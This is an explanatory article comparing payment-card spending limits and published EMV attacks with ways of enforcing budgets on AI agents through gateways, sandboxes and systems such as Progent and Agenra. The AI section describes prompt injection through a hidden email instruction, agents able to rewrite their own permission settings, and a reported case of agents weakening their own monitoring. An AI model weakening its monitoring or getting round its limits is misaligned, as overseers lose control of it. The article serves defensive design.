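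These payments went online and the banks approved them. The card had produced a genuine cryptogram, so the bank's main check succeeded. The banks would have found the contradiction if they had looked more closely, because a plastic card can't read a fingerprint and the data sent to the bank indicates which kind of device was used. *SoK* (Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on contactless payments, lists the failure to compare these two facts as a separate flaw.

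Mastercard does protect this information, but Basin and colleagues found in 2023 that an attacker could make the protection fail without stopping the payment. If card authentication failed early, Mastercard's rules allowed the terminal to skip the rest of it and rely on the bank's online approval. The bank's check covers less information than the card's signature does. The list of ways to verify the cardholder was among the unprotected data, and the team made payments of up to 500 Swiss francs without a PIN.

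The acquirer could have prevented this by adding failed card authentication to the terminal's list of reasons for immediate refusal. None of the terminals the researchers tested included it on that list. Hofmeier and colleagues point out that EMVCo recommends entries for failed authentication only on the other two lists. A terminal that followed the recommendation would therefore have sent the payment to the bank, which would have approved it.

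One bank did stop the attack by having the terminal require the customer to insert the card and enter a PIN. The bank's engineers said they had adjusted their fraud detection after reading about earlier attacks, but they didn't reveal what had triggered it this time.

#### Why repairs don't last

Basin and colleagues say the 2023 flaw could be repaired at the card, the terminal, the issuer or the network. Repairing it at the network is quickest because there are billions of cards but only a few networks. After an earlier attack, in which a terminal processed a Mastercard card as if it were a Visa card, Mastercard began checking on its own network that the card number matched the brand.

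That stopped the attack without fixing its cause, which was that the data identifying the card's brand to the terminal was unprotected. The 2023 team used the same weakness against Maestro, Mastercard's debit brand. Hofmeier and colleagues describe this as a cat-and-mouse game. A network check also can't protect a terminal that is offline at the time of the sale.

A survey of the attacks identifies unprotected data as an especially prominent cause. The signature covers some of the data and the cryptogram covers some, but which data each one covers differs between Visa and Mastercard. The public standard also doesn't specify what the issuing bank must check, so a company that designs a terminal can't know which mistakes the bank will catch. The survey also attributes the flaws to the complexity of the standard and the need to keep older equipment working. Even a known weakness can be expensive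 to fix, because stricter checks turn away some genuine customers, and the lost sales may cost more than the fraud.

In another example, from August 2026, researchers showed that an expired contactless card could still complete a purchase because the card's signature doesn't cover the expiry date that the terminal reads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn expired credit cards can be brought back from the dead*. The terminal's expiry check is therefore unreliable, since the date it reads may not be the one the issuer set. The attacker needs to have the card. The Hacker News' *Zombie Card Attack Can Revive Expired Visa Cards for Contactless Payments* (2026) describes the
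attack as a weakness in Visa payments that worked at one tested American bank.

### Transport cards with a balance that can be rewritten

Some transport cards do fail in the way the obvious explanation predicts. On a stored-value card, the balance is a number in the card's memory. The gate reads the number, subtracts the fare and writes the new balance back. This suits buses and busy stations, where a gate has to work in a fraction of a second and may have no connection.

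The simplest of these cards are little more than a memory protected by a secret key. The chip accepts any change from a device that has the key, without checking whether the new balance makes sense. If the encryption is weak enough, someone can recover the key, write a higher balance and travel without paying. Researchers demonstrated this kind of weakness in the late 2000s on a type of chip that many transport systems used.

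A terminal has no command to lower the count on an EMV chip, and under strict settings only the issuer can reset it. On a simple transport card, every gate must be able to write the balance, so the company that sells the credit isn't the only one able to add money.

Transport companies have dealt with the problem by adopting cards with stronger encryption, or by keeping the balance in a central account and using the card only to identify the passenger. Rewriting the card then doesn't change the balance. But a gate that has lost its connection can't check the balance, and has to let passengers through on some other basis.

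### Was the counter to blame?

The table sets out, for each case, which limit failed and whether anyone altered the record on a genuine chip.

| Case | Limit that failed | Record on a genuine chip altered? | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign currency (2014) | No-PIN limit and offline allowance | No | The limits cover every kind of payment |
| Plastic card taken for a phone (2025) | Phones-only rule and no-PIN limit | No | Only a phone has the feature, and the network will check the rest |
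| £25,000 payment (2025) | None on a real card; the merchant's limit held | No genuine chip involved | The terminal has checked the signature |
| Visa payment without a PIN (2020) | No-PIN limit | No | The report about the cardholder is true |
| Mastercard payment without a PIN (2023) | No-PIN limit | No | The bank's check can replace the terminal's |
| Expired Visa card (2026) | Expiry date | No | The date is the one the issuer set |
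| Stored-value transport cards | Balance | Yes | Only the transport company's machines can write the balance |

In most of the EMV cases, someone relied on information from a card or phone without verifying it. In the foreign-currency case, the information was accurate, but the rules didn't say what to do with it. These cases don't support the idea that a limit fails because the counter is on the card.

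Moving the counter to the bank wouldn't have prevented the two payments without a PIN, which the banks approved online. Banks also don't always use the records they have. The bank receives the chip's transaction number with each payment, and a number out of order is a warning sign. Hofmeier and colleagues report experiments in which the chip counted correctly but many issuing banks failed to check the order properly.

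Contact with the bank would have stopped other attacks, including the £25,000 payment. But that is a problem with being offline, not with where the counter is. A disconnected terminal could not have reached a counter at the bank, so the shop would have had to refuse every sale or accept the payment without counting it.

This evidence should be treated with care because attackers, like researchers with limited time, choose the easiest route. Nobody needs to break into a chip if they can make the terminal skip the PIN. According to the survey, researchers keep finding new ways to extract secret keys from chips, and manufacturers keep adding defences. The survey also suggests that criminals would gain little from extracting the keys, since they need to have the card anyway and could simply use it.

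That reasoning applies to a thief with someone else's card. A cardholder who wants to spend more than the offline allowance has a better reason to attack the counter, because it enforces that limit. An AI agent trying to exceed its own limit would have the same reason. Studies of stolen cards show that chip counters have rarely been the weakest part of the system, but not how well a counter would withstand a determined attack by the spender it is meant to restrain.

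### Fraud outside the laboratory

Most card fraud doesn't involve bypassing contactless limits. Criminals stole £594.9 million through British cards in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body. About 71% of that came from purchases made online, by phone or by post with stolen card details. Contactless fraud, on both cards and phones, came to £46.8 million, 8% more than the year before.

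The report attributes much of the fraud in shops to simple methods, such as distracting people to steal their cards and watching them enter their PINs. A thief who taps a stolen card for less than the no-PIN limit hasn't bypassed the limit, and the bank has accepted that loss in exchange for convenience. These losses may rise because British banks can now set their own contactless limits, as the software company FICO notes in *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics*.

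Counterfeit cards cost £4.7 million in 2025, down from £36.9 million in 2016. Criminals copy the magnetic stripe that many cards still carry, then use the counterfeits mostly in countries that haven't switched to chip and PIN. The figures don't show how much fraud, if any, involved offline payments or a bypassed limit.

Criminals have probably used at least one attack of the kind that researchers study. In 2010, researchers showed that when a chip checked a PIN, it sent the result to the terminal unprotected. Criminals in France and Belgium are believed to have exploited this weakness in 2010 and 2011. Basin and colleagues cite an analysis of about 7,000 fraudulent payments worth €600,000 in total, averaging roughly €86 each. The flaw closely resembles the one in Visa's contactless payments a decade later, since in both cases the terminal relied on an unprotected report that the cardholder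 had been verified.

Criminals also use relay fraud, in which they pass signals between a card and a distant terminal. The chip's counter can work perfectly throughout. The valid signature shows that a genuine card has responded, but the terminal wrongly treats the card as nearby. Visa describes relay fraud as an emerging global threat that begins with a message to the victim. A 2026 campaign combined deceptive phone calls with malicious software on the victim's phone, according to TechRadar's *Android users targeted by new WindRelay malware which can clone contactless cards*.

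Criminals are also attacking offline approval itself. In *Preventing EMV Offline Contactless Fraud*, the terminal maker Verifone warns of criminals who use phone wallets to imitate payments that a card has approved offline. It considers the risk greatest in businesses with many small sales. Adyen's *Four in-person fraud trends reshaping retail* (2026) describes the same practice with fabricated cards, and a related one in which criminals try to make the terminal act as if the issuer can't be reached and store the payment for later. Adyen says its own terminals block both.

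Like the £25,000 experiment, these frauds work only if a terminal accepts an approval without verifying that an issuer's chip produced it. The merchant usually bears the loss. Both companies sell protection against these frauds, and neither gives a figure for total losses.

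## How much can be lost before contact returns?

If a card's limits cover every payment and its chip counts correctly, the bank can calculate in advance the most it can lose before the card next makes contact. This maximum, the card's exposure, depends on the upper limits on the total amount and number of payments, and on the largest single payment a terminal will accept offline.

### The exposure of one card

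Take a card that can approve up to €150 and up to five payments offline, in shops where the largest offline payment is €50. Five payments of €50 would come to €250, but the amount limit stops the card at €150. If the largest payment were €20, the card would run out of payments first, at €100. The exposure is whichever figure is smaller:

*exposure = the smaller of (amount limit) and (count limit × largest payment)*

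This assumes that the chip includes the current payment in its check. If it checks only earlier payments, a card at exactly €150 can still approve one more, so each limit stretches by one payment:

*exposure = the smaller of (amount limit + largest payment) and ((count limit + 1) × largest payment)*

The table applies both formulas to the same card, with limits of €150 and five payments.

| Largest single payment | Exposure if the current payment counts | Exposure if only earlier payments count |
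|---|---|---|
| €20 | €100 | €120 |
| €50 | €150 | €200 |
| €200 | €150 | €350 |

The last row uses the €200 maximum that Mastercard plans for offline purchases in Europe. In that row, the order of the check matters more than the limit itself, because a single payment made when the total is near the limit can more than double the exposure. A bank that sets a low limit on the total therefore gains little if it checks the total before adding the new payment.

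Exposure is the most the bank can lose during one period without contact. The bank may lose less, and it loses nothing if the customer can cover the full €150. A customer whose card refills every week could spend €7,800 offline in a year, but the bank can check the account before each refill and stop refilling the card after the first €150.

### From one card to a fleet

A bank with a million of these cards has a combined exposure of €150 million, but few banks would expect to lose anything close to that. Britain, for example, has 98.7 million contactless debit cards and 58.8 million contactless credit cards, according to UK Finance. If thieves had stolen them all in 2025 and spent £300 on each, then the usual maximum before a PIN, they would have taken about £47 billion, roughly a thousand times the actual contactless fraud that year.

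Thieves steal cards a few at a time, and the owners report them, so losses on different cards are nearly independent. A bank can therefore predict the yearly total fairly well without considering the maximum possible loss.

The €150 million maximum becomes relevant when one cause affects every card at once. In a national outage, all the cards lose contact in the same hour and many customers start using their allowances. Most of them will still be able to repay the bank. If 2% of the million customers spent the full €150 and never repaid it, the bank would lose €3 million. But that 2% is a guess about how people would behave in an event that hasn't happened before, while the maximum follows from the limits.

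For AI agents, the maximum loss is probably the better guide even on an ordinary day. A thousand agents built on the same model can misread the same web page in the same way, so their errors are much less independent than card thefts.

### Sharing one total

An overseer may want to cap the whole fleet's spending as well as each member's. This is easy when every spender can reach a central record, which subtracts each payment from the shared total. Disconnected spenders can't consult the record, so two of them could each spend the same last €50.

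The solution is to divide the total among the spenders before contact breaks and let each use only its own share. If the shares add up to no more than the total, their combined spending can't exceed it, whoever spends first.

O'Neil worked out a version of this for databases in *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986). A database usually stops two users from taking the same stock by locking the record until the first user has finished. That is fine for a transaction that lasts a second, but a lock can block everyone else for hours if the transaction has to wait for a person's decision or for a broken line to be repaired.

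With O'Neil's escrow method, a program requests a quantity in advance. The database grants the request only if it could still fulfil every request it has already granted, in whatever order the programs finish. It then reserves that quantity and leaves the rest available to other users. The name comes from banking, where escrow can mean part of a balance that the bank holds for a particular purpose.

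*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) adapts the idea for databases with copies in several parts of the world. Its "bounded counter" divides a limit among the copies. In the paper's example, a counter starts at 40 and must not fall below 10, so the copies can subtract 30 between them. With three copies, each can receive an allowance of 10. A copy can then subtract 5 from the counter by using half its allowance, without contacting the others, which would take up to hundreds of milliseconds when the copies are on different continents.

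A copy that runs short can refuse the operation or request some of another copy's rights. These transfers are safe even when the copies have out-of-date information about each other. Only the copy that holds a right can use it or give it away, so each copy has a complete record of its own deductions. It may not yet have a record of rights sent by another copy, but this can only make it underestimate how many rights it has.

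The guarantee depends on every copy counting honestly. Balegas and colleagues assume that a copy may crash but will otherwise follow the rules. A dishonest copy could give the same ten rights to two others, and both would spend them. Payment cards avoid this problem because cardholders can't transfer an allowance.

#### What slicing costs

If 1,000 disconnected spenders have €50 each, they can spend €50,000 in total. If the overseer is willing to risk only €5,000 and divides it equally, each spender gets €5.

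If 100 of them each need €50 and the other 900 need nothing, their needs come to exactly €5,000, which the total would have covered. But the 100 can spend only €500 between them, because the other €4,500 is allotted to spenders who don't need it. The cap holds, but nine-tenths of the spending that the overseer would have allowed is refused.

The overseer can reduce this waste in several ways:

- It can give larger slices to the spenders most likely to need them, if it can tell who they are.
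- It can hold some of the total back. With €2 each and €3,000 in reserve, a spender that regains contact can ask for more, but one that stays disconnected is worse off than before.
- It can allow transfers between spenders that can reach each other but not the overseer. This needs some protection against giving the same money away twice.
- It can hand out more than €5,000 and rely on most of it going unspent.

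Banks give card customers useful offline allowances, but can then only estimate the total loss. The estimate is most likely to be wrong in a long outage, when many customers need their allowances at once.

An overseer also can't safely reassign a share of the budget held by a spender that has lost contact, because the spender may have already used it. If an AI agent with €50 starts ten copies of itself, each with its own €50, the most that can be lost rises from €50 to €550. To keep the original cap, the agent would have to share its €50 with the copies.

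### A cash machine without a connection

Using slices keeps a shared total exact, but it means refusing some payments that the total could have covered. The alternative is to allow those payments and accept that the total may be wrong for a while. Computer scientist Eric Brewer used the example of a cash machine to explain this choice in *CAP Twelve Years Later* (2012), an article about what computer systems can do when a network splits.

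The bank's rule is that an account must not fall below zero. A disconnected cash machine can keep accepting deposits without breaking that rule, but it can't check whether a withdrawal would break it. If the machine refused all withdrawals, the rule would hold but nobody could get cash. Brewer's machine instead allows withdrawals up to a fixed sum, such as $200.

A customer with $50 in the account could then withdraw $200 and end up $150 overdrawn. When the connection returns, the bank discovers the overdraft, charges a fee and expects repayment. The bank accepted an error in order to stay open, knowing beforehand that the error could not exceed $200.

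That assumes one machine. If each machine counted only its own withdrawals, a customer could visit five disconnected machines and take $1,000. A count on the customer's card would prevent this.

A bank could avoid the error by setting the money aside, as O'Neil's method does. Each time it refilled a card's €150 allowance, it would take €150 out of the balance available for other payments. The customer would then be spending their own money offline instead of borrowing from the bank. This could suit people under 18, whom Swedish banks exclude from offline payments because minors can't have overdrafts. But a customer with €160 in the account would have only €10 left for everything else, even if an outage never came.

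### Who chooses the no-PIN limits?

The issuer chooses the offline allowance, within what its card network and central bank expect, but lawmakers have often set the maximum for the no-PIN limit. European rules normally require customers to prove their identity with two kinds of evidence, such as a card and a PIN, but allow exceptions.

*Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's payment standards, allows a customer to tap for up to €50 without a PIN. The bank must also apply a running limit of either €150 in total or five taps in a row. It applies only one of these, according to *Contactless payments at point of sale*, a published answer from the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator.

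The €150 limit applies to the total of "previous" contactless payments, before the current one is added. After three €50 taps, that total is exactly €150 and the rule still permits a fourth, so a thief could take €200. A bank that counts taps instead would allow €250, if the current tap is one of the five.

Britain had the same wording with higher limits. *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025), from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reproduces that wording in order to delete it. The limits were £100 for the current tap and £300 or five taps for those before it, so a bank could have let a thief take £400 under a limit usually described as £300. Banks were free to be stricter, and some may well have counted the current payment towards the £300.

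#### One limit in two places

The bank that put the question to the EBA had split its no-PIN limit in two. The chip held one part for offline payments, and the bank's own system held the rest. Once a customer had used up the offline part, the card had to go online.

This is a small case of slicing, in which a €150 limit might be split into €50 on the chip and €100 at the bank. The two parts could never total more than €150, even when the chip and the bank were out of contact. Like other slicing, it also strands money. The bank said that when a customer had used up the offline part, the terminal declined the tap with a standard message. It didn't explain why or mention that the customer could still pay by inserting the card and entering a PIN.

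The bank asked what should reset the count. The EBA answered that any in-person payment or cash withdrawal with full identity checks does, but an online purchase does not. That seems sensible, since someone who has lost a card can still use its details to shop online while a thief taps the card in shops.

#### A counter for each device

The EBA says in *Application of the low-value contactless exemption* that a plastic card and its digital version on a phone need separate counts, even when both draw on the same account. Three devices on one account could therefore each have a €150 limit.

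This looks like a loophole, but the firm that put the question had a good argument for it. With a shared counter, a customer who entered a PIN on one device would reset the count for all of them, including a card that had fallen out of a pocket that morning. Separate counters keep the lost card's limit in force. The price is that the most an account can lose rises with every device the customer adds. (In practice a phone adds little risk of this kind, because it usually checks a fingerprint or a face for each payment.)

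#### Britain removes its caps

On 19 March 2026, Britain removed the £100 cap and the running limits. A bank can now accept a tap without a PIN whenever it identifies the payment as low-risk, and can set its own limits or have none. The change followed a letter from the Prime Minister asking regulators to support economic growth, according to the FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025).

Of 155 public submissions to the consultation, 84% opposed the plan, mainly because respondents expected more fraud. People who answer a consultation aren't a representative sample, but banks also had doubts. UK Finance told the regulator on their behalf that the £100 limit was still appropriate, and that a higher one would bring little economic benefit and could encourage card theft.

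The FCA replied that banks would be cautious because they would pay for the fraud. So far the FCA has been right. In March 2026, none of the 17 banks and card firms that had replied to White (2026) for *Banks and payment firms can now scrap the £100 contactless limit* was making an immediate change. Before April 2020, British banks also kept to an industry limit of £30 when the law allowed about £45, according to the FCA's *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025).

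Banks may be keeping the £100 limit for practical reasons as well as out of caution. Payments above £100 would need changes to shop terminals and to the industry's rules, so a bank couldn't raise the limit alone. It will take a few years to see what banks do once those obstacles are gone.

The United States, Singapore and Canada leave contactless limits to the industry, and the usual limit in Canada is C$250. The EU was reviewing its payment rules when the FCA made this comparison in March 2025.

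Most large British banks also let customers choose lower limits, and many people told the FCA that they wanted such control. Yet the industry reports that fewer than 1% of customers who could change their limit have done so, which in effect makes the bank's default the limit for nearly everyone.

### How much fraud, and who pays?

British cardholders made contactless payments worth £311 billion in 2025. Contactless fraud that year came to £46.8 million, or about 1.5p for every £100 spent. Published rates are slightly lower, at 1.3p in Payment Expert (2025), a trade news site, and 1.2p in Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped*. The difference may arise because the fraud total covers phone payments and the spending total may not. For card fraud of all kinds, UK Finance reports 5.7p per £100 in 2025, down from 8.4p in 2016.

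The low rate occurred with limits in place, so it can't show what would happen without them. The FCA tried to estimate this by modelling limits of £150 per tap and £450 in total. It assumed that banks and criminals would behave as they did in 2021, when the £100 limit came in. In this deliberately pessimistic case, fraud would grow by up to £31.3 million a year over three years, which Payment Expert describes as a 131% increase. Since £31.3 million is only about two-thirds of the 2025 total, the 131% presumably refers to the rise by the end of the third year.

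Card fraud in British shops, with or without a PIN, rose from £48.3 million in 2021 to £88.7 million in 2023 and has hardly changed since. The higher limit may have contributed, but the rise is hard to interpret because the pandemic had kept people out of shops, and the figure had been £64.3 million in 2019.

When a thief uses a British card, the bank normally has to refund the customer. It can refuse if it shows that the customer acted fraudulently. Retail Systems says the bank can also refuse if it proves negligence, and that customers who don't report a loss promptly may have to bear up to £35. These exceptions seem to matter little in practice. UK Finance says customers get a full refund in more than 98% of unauthorised fraud cases.

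British banks now choose the no-PIN limit and pay for most of what goes wrong under it. This gives them a reason to weigh fraud against convenience, and it is the FCA's main argument for letting them decide. The incentive is weaker when someone else sets the limit, as when Mastercard sets minimum limits for stand-in approvals but the issuer bears the loss. The incentive also doesn't cover harms that don't appear in a bank's accounts, such as the theft itself and the trouble of replacing a card.

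The refund rules cover payments that the customer didn't authorise. They don't help a customer who spends the full offline allowance during an outage without having the money. That customer owes the bank the overdraft, and the bank loses only what it fails to collect.

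## Where should an AI agent's limits be enforced?

Calculating a card's exposure depends on its chip counting correctly and refusing payments once the allowance runs out. An AI agent has no such chip, so its designers have to choose where to keep the count and which component will block the next action when the count reaches the limit. They could instead ask a person to approve every step, but people are often unavailable, and recent measurements suggest that they review requests poorly even when they are available.

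### When the overseer is out of reach

A card loses contact with its issuer when a connection fails, but an agent can go unsupervised even when every connection is working, because the person overseeing it may be asleep. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. But the longest 0.1% of its stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The self-driving company Nuro has research agents work through the night and leave finished code for review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

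A person overseeing AI agents may have too much to check. One programming agent can start several others that work in parallel, and an agent that makes payments can act far faster than a person can review its actions. Human involvement also falls as tasks get harder. Among Anthropic's business customers, people had some part in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to estimate these figures. It thinks involvement falls partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

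### How well do people review requests?

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user before each action by default, and users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. In a better test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

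Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automatic check that looks for destructive or irreversible actions. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so having a tired person review every command as well would have reduced the share getting through only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still misses 11% of the dangerous commands.

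A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have moved from approving actions to watching the agent, which works only while someone is there.

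People are more demanding when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task, and they reject 39% of plans. A user may reject a plan because it is a clumsy way to do the job, so this rate doesn't measure alertness to danger. Still, it gives some support to the card design, in which the issuer makes one considered decision about an allowance and then leaves individual purchases alone. Approving a hundred requests by reflex is more like the lenient card setting that refills the allowance without proof from the issuer, because the agent gets permission to continue without anyone checking.

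### Which part of an agent is the chip?

A card's spending limit restrains the cardholder, who decides where to go and what to buy. The chip is the issuer's device, and the cardholder can take it anywhere but can't change its count. In an agent, the AI model makes the decisions, so it corresponds to the cardholder rather than the card. The chip corresponds to the enforcement point, which is the component that can block an action whatever the model decides.

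| Card system | Agent system |
|---|---|
| Cardholder | AI model |
| Chip | Enforcement point |
| Issuer | Overseer |
| Terminal | Service that receives the agent's request |
| Secret key in the chip | Passwords and keys that make services act |
| Offline allowance | Budget of money or actions |
| Authenticated reply that refills the allowance | Approval that the model can't forge |

Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) propose a similar division in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note from the International Monetary Fund. A payment system has to apply its rules the same way every time, but an AI model can respond differently to identical requests. They therefore put the model in a layer that interprets the user's wishes and makes plans, and leave authorisation and settlement to separate layers with fixed rules. They offer this as a design principle and don't claim that all existing systems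 follow it.

A component that only watches an agent can't enforce the agent's limits. The documentation for OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a service that looks for agents departing from their intended work, warns that an action may be complete before the service detects a problem, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. Similarly, a bank that receives a worthless cryptogram after an offline sale finds out too late to stop the sale.

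The comparison with cards is loose in some respects. A customer needs the chip to pay by card in a shop, but an agent often runs on the user's own computer with all of the user's access rights, and may have several ways to do the same thing. An agent can also start working for someone else in the middle of a task, because it may follow instructions hidden in a web page or email it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. The nearest card equivalent is theft of the card halfway through a shopping trip, with most of the allowance unspent.

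### Anderson's three conditions

The US Air Force had a related problem in the early 1970s. It wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer and write their own programs on it, although any of them might be hostile. Operating systems of the time had more than 100,000 instructions, many of which had unrestricted access to the machine, so a mistake almost anywhere could expose everything. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed assigning protection to a much smaller component, called a reference monitor. Each time a program tried to use data, devices or other programs, the monitor would check whether the program's user was allowed to do so.

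Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking. Nobody it restrains must be able to tamper with it, the system must always consult it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test until they are sure it is correct.

A payment chip resists tampering well but does less well on the other two conditions. Most of the published attacks bypassed the limits instead of altering the count, and the standard is so long that few people can be sure it is correct.

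### Five places to keep the limit

The table compares five places where a designer could put an agent's limit. The last column assumes that the agent can still reach the enforcement point, but that neither of them can reach the overseer.

| Where the limit is | Who can change the count? | What happens without the overseer? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions or memory | The model, and anyone whose text it reads | The model carries on, and nothing else stops it |
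| Code beside the agent, with the same access rights | The agent, if it can write to the code or its files | The count continues if the agent leaves it alone |
| A separate gateway that holds the passwords and keys | Whoever runs the gateway | The gateway allows what is left of the budget, then refuses |
| Protected hardware | Whoever controls the hardware's keys | The hardware approves what is left of the budget, then refuses |
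| The service that receives the request | The service | The service applies the last limit it was given |

#### Instructions and neighbouring code

The easiest method is to tell the model to spend no more than €50. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) applies Anderson's conditions to common defences for agents and finds that written instructions meet none of them. The model may not follow the rule. Text from a web page reaches the model in the same input as the rule and can override it. No one can inspect the model closely enough to prove what effect the rule will have. In a long task, the software may also lose the rule when it condenses earlier conversation to save space. An instruction is still worth giving because models usually follow it, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the limit.

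Ordinary code can count more reliably than a model, as long as the agent can't change the code or the count. Li and colleagues tested three programming agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each check on file access applied to a single tool, so it didn't cover the same action taken through another tool. With approvals switched off, each agent could write to its own settings file, although the researchers didn't test whether the program would adopt the changes. A spending count in such a file would be no safer than the balance on a simple transport card. This matters even if the agent isn't hostile. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

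Keeping the check on the same computer can still work if the operating system denies the agent access to it. Confining an agent in this way, in what programmers call a sandbox, meets all three of Anderson's conditions in Li and colleagues' assessment. But a sandbox mainly controls which files and connections an agent can use, and a spending limit also needs a count. Li and colleagues found no built-in limits on the number of files, the memory or even the tokens that agents use. (Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge, so an agent that uses too many is also spending too much money.)

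#### A gateway with the keys

A gateway is a separate program, preferably on another machine, that holds the passwords and keys for the services an agent uses. The agent asks the gateway to send an email or make a payment, and the gateway does so if the request is within the budget. This is probably the closest practical equivalent of the card's chip for most agents. The agent can make any number of requests, but it can't access the gateway's count of how much of the budget has been used, and it can't use the services directly without the keys.

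This arrangement works only if the agent has no other copy of the keys. Suppose a gateway allows ten emails a day, but the user has left a webmail account open in a browser that the agent can operate. The limit then covers only the emails that go through the gateway. A card limit that doesn't cover foreign currency has the same kind of gap.

A gateway also helps with agents that start other agents. In Li and colleagues' tests, a sub-agent could write outside its assigned folder in exactly the cases where its parent could, so each new agent had the parent's full permissions. A gateway can keep a single count for all of them, so starting more agents doesn't increase the exposure. Agents that lose contact with the gateway can't spend anything through it, which is safe but may leave a job half finished.

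#### Hardware and the receiving service

A protected chip could store the signing keys so that even the computer's owner can't easily read or alter them. It could also keep a counter that only goes up, like a payment card's transaction number. If the count were kept in an ordinary file, restoring yesterday's backup would also restore yesterday's unspent budget. But the chip can limit only actions that need its signature, so it could block a payment over the limit but couldn't stop an agent from deleting a folder.

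The service an agent uses, such as a bank, can also enforce a limit. The agent can't alter a count on the bank's computers, and it can't request a payment if it loses its connection to the bank. However, the bank needs to recognise the agent, because if the agent logs in as the user, the bank will apply the user's limits. Each service also counts only the activity it handles, as a shop's terminal does, so five services that each allow €50 will allow €250 in total.

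A designer can have a gateway track the total and have services cap each action. Payment cards already work this way, with the chip keeping a running total and the terminal applying a floor limit to each transaction.

### Progent: rules for each action

Several research systems check an agent's actions from outside the model. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one that checks each tool call (a request by the model to use a piece of software) against a list of rules. A rule might let the agent send messages on the workplace app Slack, but only to Alice. The system blocks any call that no rule allows.

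In Progent, an AI model drafts the first set of rules from the user's request, before it reads anything from outside. The model can propose changes as the task goes on. A conventional program then uses formal logic to check whether the new rules would permit anything the old ones didn't. If so, Progent asks for approval; otherwise, it adopts them immediately. Similarly, the chip on a properly configured payment card can refuse a payment by itself but needs the issuer to refill its allowance.

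In the paper's main example, an agent is summarising a user's emails when it reads one with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt and returns an explanation, and the agent then finishes the summary.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks, including banking, travel booking and office work, with hostile instructions planted in the data. The agent used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on one set, AgentDojo, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the other, ASB. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Some newer models are less vulnerable even without Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

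For the main tests, the researchers assumed a careless user who approves every request to widen the rules. They call this a worst case, but the 97% approval rate in Claude Code suggests that it may be fairly normal. Because every request was approved, the logical check on new rules blocked nothing in those tests. The improvement came from the model drafting sensible rules and Progent enforcing them strictly. When a person reviewed the first rules and every proposed expansion, no attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval, so reviewers might not be too tired to read them.

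*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. Progent is easiest to install as a gateway between the agent and its outside tools, but the gateway doesn't cover tools built into the agent. CaMeL, another 2025 system, separates the user's instructions from outside data more thoroughly, but developers have to redesign the agent to use it, and it makes the agent less useful, according to Shi and colleagues.

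Progent doesn't keep a running total of spending. Each rule applies to one call at a time, so it can cap a payment at €50 but can't count the payments. Progent therefore resembles a floor limit without an offline allowance.

### Agenra: a count outside the model

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a system that counts an agent's actions. In its example, an agent has to send Alice the public parts of a private report once. The user's permissions allow one send, and so does the application's separate list. Both lists have to allow an action, much as both the card's chip and the terminal have to accept an offline payment.

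Agenra deducts the action from both budgets before the email tool runs, and it doesn't refund the action if the tool fails. An email program that reports an error may have sent the message anyway, so a refund could let the agent send it twice. As a result, an agent with a budget of one can't retry after a real failure. Dyad, an open-source app builder that the researchers examined, does refund failed messages.

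The order of the steps in a check matters for both agents and cards. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that holds each request, works out the state that would result, and saves that state only if it allows the action. A card works the same way if it includes the current payment when it checks its limit.

Agenra can also require an approval that covers only one exact action. If the agent edits the summary after a person has approved it, the approval no longer applies. The agent can use each approval only once, so a person who approves a €20 payment hasn't approved the next one.

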